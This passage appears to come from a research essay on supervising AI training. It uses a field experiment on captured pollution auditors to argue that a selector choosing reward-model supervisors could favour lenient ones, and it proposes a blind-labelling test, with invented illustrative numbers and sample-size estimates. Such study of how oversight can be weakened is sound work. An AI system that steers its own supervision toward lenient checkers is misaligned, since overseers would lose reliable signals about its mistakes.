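A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the choice of supervisor can matter among people. Industrial plants there had to have pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned auditors at random to one group of plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution. The parallel with a selector is only partial, because a reward model,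 unlike an auditor who wants to be hired again, has no reason to shade its verdicts. But a selector could still favour lenient supervisors, as a plant could keep lenient auditors. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from ending the plants' control over that choice, because it changed assignment, pay and checking together. The repeated measurements carry over most easily, because they would reveal false reports whatever the cause.

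### Testing the objections

A developer could make similar repeat measurements on a selector. The test proposed here measures how often a supervisor is right when it rejects the learner's answer. The closest published measurement, Wu and Lu's replay of labelled pairs, scored all of a router's labels together, so a router could do well by confirming answers that were already right.

The developer would save a sample of the learner's answers during training and collect every candidate supervisor's verdict on them, including those the selector passed over. For each answer, the program notes the verdict of the supervisor that the selector chose and of one drawn at random. People, or a reliable automatic check, then label a sample of the objections without knowing which supervisor raised them. With invented numbers for 10,000 yes/no answers, the result might look like this:

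| | Selected supervisor | Random supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| Objections labelled | 355 | 355 |
| Labelled objections that were right | 249 (70%) | 213 (60%) |
| Estimated mistakes corrected | about 840 | about 1,500 |
| Estimated right answers contradicted | about 360 | about 1,000 |

The selected supervisor's objections are more reliable than the random supervisor's, by 10 percentage points with a standard error of 3.6. But it objects so rarely that it corrects little more than half as many mistakes. Counting both right and wrong objections, the selected supervisor improves on the learner's answers by about 480 and the random supervisor by about 500. The selector therefore brings no overall benefit and mainly picks supervisors who object less.

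The share of objections that are right is therefore not enough by itself. In the earlier example, supervisor A objected to 34 of the learner's 100 answers and was right on 27 (79%), while B objected to only 5 and was right on all of them (100%). B has the higher share, but subtracting wrong objections from right ones gives 20 for A and 5 for B. This difference is how many more questions each supervisor answers correctly than the learner.

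Detecting a difference between 60% and 70% takes about 355 labels per group, or 710 in all, for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. A difference between 50% and 70% takes about 90 per group, and one between 65% and 70% takes nearly 1,400. The total falls when both supervisors object to the same answer, because one label counts for both. These figures cover a single stage of training, so a developer who expects the selector to drift would have to repeat the test later in the run.

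This sample leaves out mistakes that no supervisor objects to. To find them, the developer would also have to label some of the answers that every candidate accepted. Labelling 300 of them would measure an error rate of 10% with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. If that rate is high, the developer needs a new supervisor.
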